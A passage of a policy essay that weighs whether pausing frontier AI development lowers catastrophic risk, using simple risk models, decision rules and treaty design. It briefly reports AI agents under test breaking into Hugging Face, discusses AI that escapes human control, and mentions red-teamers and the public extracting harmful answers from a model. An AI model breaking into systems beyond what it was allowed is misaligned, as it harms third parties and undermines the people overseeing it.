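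Belrose and Matthew Barnett found GPT-4's behaviour encouraging, and Barnett complained that arguments for catastrophe rested on little firm evidence about real systems. There is more evidence now. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. One break-in doesn't show that AI will destroy humanity, but it is evidence against the assumption that legal companies know what their systems are doing, which the worry about secret laboratories depends on.

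Some support for preparing a pause now comes from the AI industry. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, as The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

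The financial stakes have grown as well. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and that a third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares. A government that paused AI might soon face voters whose savings had shrunk, which would make the pause more likely to end early and in disorder.

### The case for pausing anyway

Matthew Barnett, a critic of a pause, accepts that delay would give people more time for safety research and for working out policy, though he expects each extra year to help less than the last. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, citing the bans on CFCs and human cloning. The CFC-11 record supports his claim about the CFC ban, but it is weaker evidence about AI because a single illegal model might do a great deal of harm.

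People who evade a pause would also be hampered by having to hide their buildings, buy smuggled chips and recruit staff without advertising. They may also need the companies they are trying to overtake. *America First*, an essay on slowing AI, speculates that developers outside the United States rely on what American companies release, so they would slow down if those companies slowed down together. The essay admits that this has little empirical support and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models. Those measurements would help show whether a pause by the leading companies would slow the evaders too or let them catch up.

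AI development would also be a race without a pause, and a fair comparison has to include the dangers of that race. Governments that stay out of a pause might hurry to attract investment and researchers, as Belrose predicted, but governments already compete for these. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the present race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. So only the extra haste and hostility that a pause would cause should count against it.

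Alexander thinks it is silly to worry that a pause would lead to a world dictatorship. Treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or don't enforce them, and he expects voters to turn against an AI ban once it interferes with their laptops. These are reasons to worry less about dictatorship, but they also suggest that the ban wouldn't last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, address the same worry on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they argue that a ban need be no more invasive than controls on nuclear weapons technology, as long as governments act while the most advanced AI still requires huge numbers of specialised chips. But they answer "No" to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, because they expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper methods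 or that someone would get round the ban. They hope that by then biotechnology will have produced human researchers clever enough to build superintelligence safely.

They therefore agree with Matthew Barnett that mild controls could not hold back AI indefinitely. They disagree with him about how dangerous AI is, and so about whether a few decades of delay would be worth the trouble.

### How likely a pause must be to hold

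A simple model can show how much these arguments matter. Let *r*₀ be the risk of catastrophe with no pause, *r*₁ the risk if a pause holds and *r*₂ the risk if it leaks, and let *q* be the probability that it holds. The risk with a pause is then *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₂. Suppose that a pause that holds lowers the risk and one that leaks raises it. Enacting the pause lowers the risk overall if

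*q* > (*r*₂ − *r*₀) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁).

The figures below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these risks:

| Risk with no pause | Risk if it holds | Risk if it leaks | Extra risk from enforcement | Value that *q* must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5% | 30% | none | 0.40 |
| 20% | 5% | 22% | none | 0.12 |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | none | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 30% | 2 points | 0.48 |

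In the first row, the pause can be worth enacting even if it is more likely to leak than to hold. If a leak would raise the risk only from 20% to 22%, a one in eight chance of success is enough. If a leaky pause is no worse than no pause, any chance of success is enough. People who say that a failed pause would just leave the world where it started make this last assumption, and the backfire arguments are reasons to doubt it.

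The last row adds two points of risk from enforcement, such as the risk of a war over inspections, whether or not the pause holds. But enforcement should also make a pause more likely to hold. With the figures in the first row, raising *q* by ten percentage points lowers the risk by 2.5 points, so enforcement that adds two points of risk still reduces the total risk if it raises *q* by more than eight percentage points.

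People who are more frightened of AI can accept a lower chance of success if they agree with everyone else about the risk from a leaky pause. With *r*₁ at 5% and *r*₂ at 30%, someone who puts the risk without a pause at 10% needs *q* to be above 0.80, while someone who puts it at 28% needs it to be above only 0.08. But a pause that holds might instead cut the risk to a quarter of what it would have been, and a leaky one might raise it by half. The threshold would then be 0.40, however dangerous someone thinks AI is.

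The added risk from enforcement matters more to people who think the danger is small. Suppose someone puts the risk at 4% without a pause, 1% with a pause that holds and 6% with one that fails. She would favor a pause if its chance of holding were above 40%. If enforcement adds two percentage points of risk whether or not the pause holds, that threshold rises to 80%. If her three estimates were half as large and enforcement still added two points, the pause wouldn't be worth enacting even if it were certain to hold.

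The model also assigns the same risk to every leak. If 80% of leaks were small and left a risk of 10%, while the rest were large and left a risk of 40%, the average risk after a leak would be 16%, which is lower than the risk with no pause. So even if an opponent is right that some developers will cheat, the risk depends on how much they could build.

### Benefits and dangers outside the model

The biggest omission is what people would lose by waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by stopping ageing. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is *x*,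 launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would raise the average only to 60 years, the limit falls to about 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, and most supporters of a pause want neither. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves. In most of the cases he examines, the best delay is no more than a few years, but it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many of his assumptions, he favors moving quickly towards highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

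The model can roughly account for his argument. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Over a five-year pause, about 4% would die. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, and if the catastrophe in the model means that everyone dies, the delay is at most as bad as adding about four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. That would raise the threshold in the first row from 0.40 to at most 0.56.

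Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares about people who might live in the future will give a five-year delay much less weight, since extinction would prevent all those lives.

Other dangers could also grow during a long pause. In 2023, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought there was more than a 50% chance that, without AI, engineered diseases or social decline would ruin civilisation within a century. He therefore favoured short, carefully timed pauses, which could make AI safer without letting the other dangers get much worse.

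### Whether uncertainty favours racing

A government may have no idea how likely its rivals are to cheat, and the essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that this is a reason to race. It uses minimax regret, the rule of making the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much better the best alternative would have turned out in the same circumstances.

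The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A country that pauses can't rule out that a rival is secretly racing.
2. If the rival builds superintelligence first, the country that paused can never recover its position.
3. A country that races in secret and gets caught suffers sanctions or military strikes, which are bad but limited.
4. So the largest regret from pausing is much greater than the largest regret from racing, and the country should race.

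This version uses invented payoffs. The last column adds a possibility the argument leaves out, in which the country races and then loses control of what it builds.

| Choice | Rival pauses and inspectors catch cheats | Rival races and wins | Rival pauses, but anyone who races loses control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Race | −10 | 0 | −150 |

In the first two cases, the largest regret from pausing is 100 and the largest regret from racing is 10, so the rule recommends racing. Including the third case raises the largest regret from racing to 150, so the rule recommends pausing. The result depends on which disaster is worse. If losing control were worth only −80, the rule would again recommend racing. But a superintelligence that nobody can control might kill the citizens of the country that built it, and most governments would presumably find that worse than being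 dominated by a rival.

So the argument fails if losing control of AI is also unrecoverable and at least as bad as losing the race. A footnote in the essay contains a similar concession, that its conclusion is open to dispute if the penalty for getting caught is something like nuclear war. One reader replied that the AIs may win, in which case a country that breaks the pause loses along with everyone else.

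The essay's author replied in the comments that this makes the prize a gamble but doesn't make a pause easier to verify, since nobody can tell whether a rival is using its computers for safety research or to cheat. The author also worried that the countries and companies most willing to break a pause would be the most reckless. That is a serious reason to think an incomplete pause would be very dangerous, but it doesn't explain why governments should ignore the danger of racing.

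Minimax regret also doesn't depend on how likely each case is. In the first two columns, the rule favors racing whether the chance that the rival is cheating is one in two or one in a thousand. If the country instead compares average payoffs, it should pause when that chance is below about 9%, even if there is no danger of losing control. The essay replies that nobody can narrow down the probability, because a secret project can look just like ordinary research. That claim seems too strong, given how many chips it takes to train a frontier model.

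The essay also makes an argument about repeated games. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time can cooperate because each stands to lose future cooperation by cheating. But if one of them can win permanently, it has nothing to fear from the other's reaction. The essay concludes that cooperation requires some chance that the game will last forever.

This isn't quite right. In the earlier example of two companies, cooperation was worth 3 a round to each, cheating was worth 4 once, and racing afterwards was worth 1 a round. If a single act of cheating ends cooperation for good, keeping the promise is worth at least as much as cheating when the chance of another round is always at least one in three, even though the game is certain to end eventually. A better argument is that a cheat might win so much that losing future cooperation doesn't matter. Here too, the answer depends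 on whether the winner could control the prize.

According to *From cluelessness to clarity with a different question*, Anthony DiGiovanni applies a different rule to the same uncertainty. He counts one option as better than another only if it does better in every scenario. Pausing does better in some and worse in others, so he thinks nobody has a justified reason to prefer either. Uncertainty therefore favours racing only when combined with a particular rule and a list of disasters that leaves one out.

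### How a pause would end

The danger of an overhang depends on how governments would lift the pause, which most proposals barely cover. Lennart Finke examines this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign a limit on the computing used for training, while some weaker countries stay out. He reviews earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and finds that they mostly specify how a single country can leave. None of them specifies what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end.

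Finke thinks a good condition for relaxing the limit should track the level of risk, be easy to verify, leave countries enough control over their own affairs and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed end date is easy to verify but arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who are confident that governments won't renew the agreement can also spend its last years preparing to expand, which would add to the jump that Belrose feared.

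Other conditions are open to manipulation. Companies that want to resume would try to satisfy the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose. If governments agreed to relax the limit after a period without accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A safety test may also be easier to pass than it looks. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

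He recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new international organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

A signatory could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to compete, the signatories would have time to respond before it finished building. He would omit the right to leave if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

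This plan answers part of the backfire case. Governments would raise the limit in steps, which reduces the jump, and the agreement couldn't quietly become permanent, the outcome Matthew Barnett feared. The plan is weakest if the signatories disagree after five years, because the country most eager to resume could reject every proposed condition and extension, and the limit might then disappear all at once. Finke suggests that approval from only some signatories might be enough. No single country would then have a veto, but a powerful country might not join an agreement that others could extend against its will.

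### One company, a coalition or the whole world

A pause by one company is the easiest to start. Anthropic wrote in June 2026, in a passage quoted by Dawn, that such a pause is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than a joint one. Lawfare reports that a one-company pause would change which company is in front. Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this an extremely complex form of arms control.

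The model can compare pauses of different sizes, again with invented figures. The risk with no pause is 20%.

| Who pauses | Chance that it holds | Risk if it holds | Risk if it leaks | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leading company | 90% | 21% | 20% | 20.9% |
| A coalition including the United States and China | 70% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Every country | 30% | 5% | 30% | 22.5% |

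A pause by one company, unlike the others, does harm if the company keeps it. A less careful rival takes the lead, which raises the risk to 21%, and the risk falls back to 20% if the company abandons the pause. A global pause has the best result if it holds, but it has the highest overall risk because it is so likely to leak. The coalition's pause has a lower overall risk, although it would achieve less than a global pause under full compliance.

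These figures would change if one pause made another more likely. Suppose there is otherwise no chance of a coalition. The company's pause would lower the overall risk if its example created more than about an 18% chance of one. Karnofsky used similar reasoning about a single country. He thought it would probably be good for the United States to legislate a moratorium on larger training runs, even if enforcement was weak at first, because the law would show other countries how seriously it took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and nobody enforced it properly. He said he had very low confidence in the first judgement and was also guessing about the second. (He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

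Given these figures, someone who judges a policy by its expected effect will choose the coalition, though she might still campaign for a global pause if that made the coalition easier to form.

Estlund could agree with her and still say that every developer ought to stop. He might compare the companies to his two doctors, each of whom has a duty to act only if the other will. A company can then cite its rivals' racing as its reason for continuing, but only if it would stop if they did. Enoch would likewise let a government reject a treaty because other countries will cheat, but not because the government itself plans to cheat.

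Rule consequentialists have to consider developers who reject the rule. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 90% chance of accepting the rule "Never build one". The chance that all ten accept it is about 35%. A better code might require developers to stop if the others also stop and let them check, and require governments to deal with any who refuse. Hooker's rule about preventing disasters doesn't settle the matter by itself, because supporters and opponents of a pause both say they are preventing one.

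A pause by one company appeals most to people who think it is wrong to expose everyone to a large risk of death without their consent. On their view, a company should refuse to build a system that does this even if a worse company will build it instead, much as the sheriff in Huemer's example should refuse to frame an innocent man even to prevent a riot. The pause might raise the risk from 20% to 20.9%, but the company would no longer be imposing it.

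Rights can also count against a wider pause, depending on how governments enforce it. Matthew Barnett points out that stopping progress in training methods would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech. If a government imprisoned a researcher for publishing such a method, Husak's conditions would require it to show that punishing her made a catastrophe less likely. That would be hard if laboratories outside the coalition were free to publish the same method.
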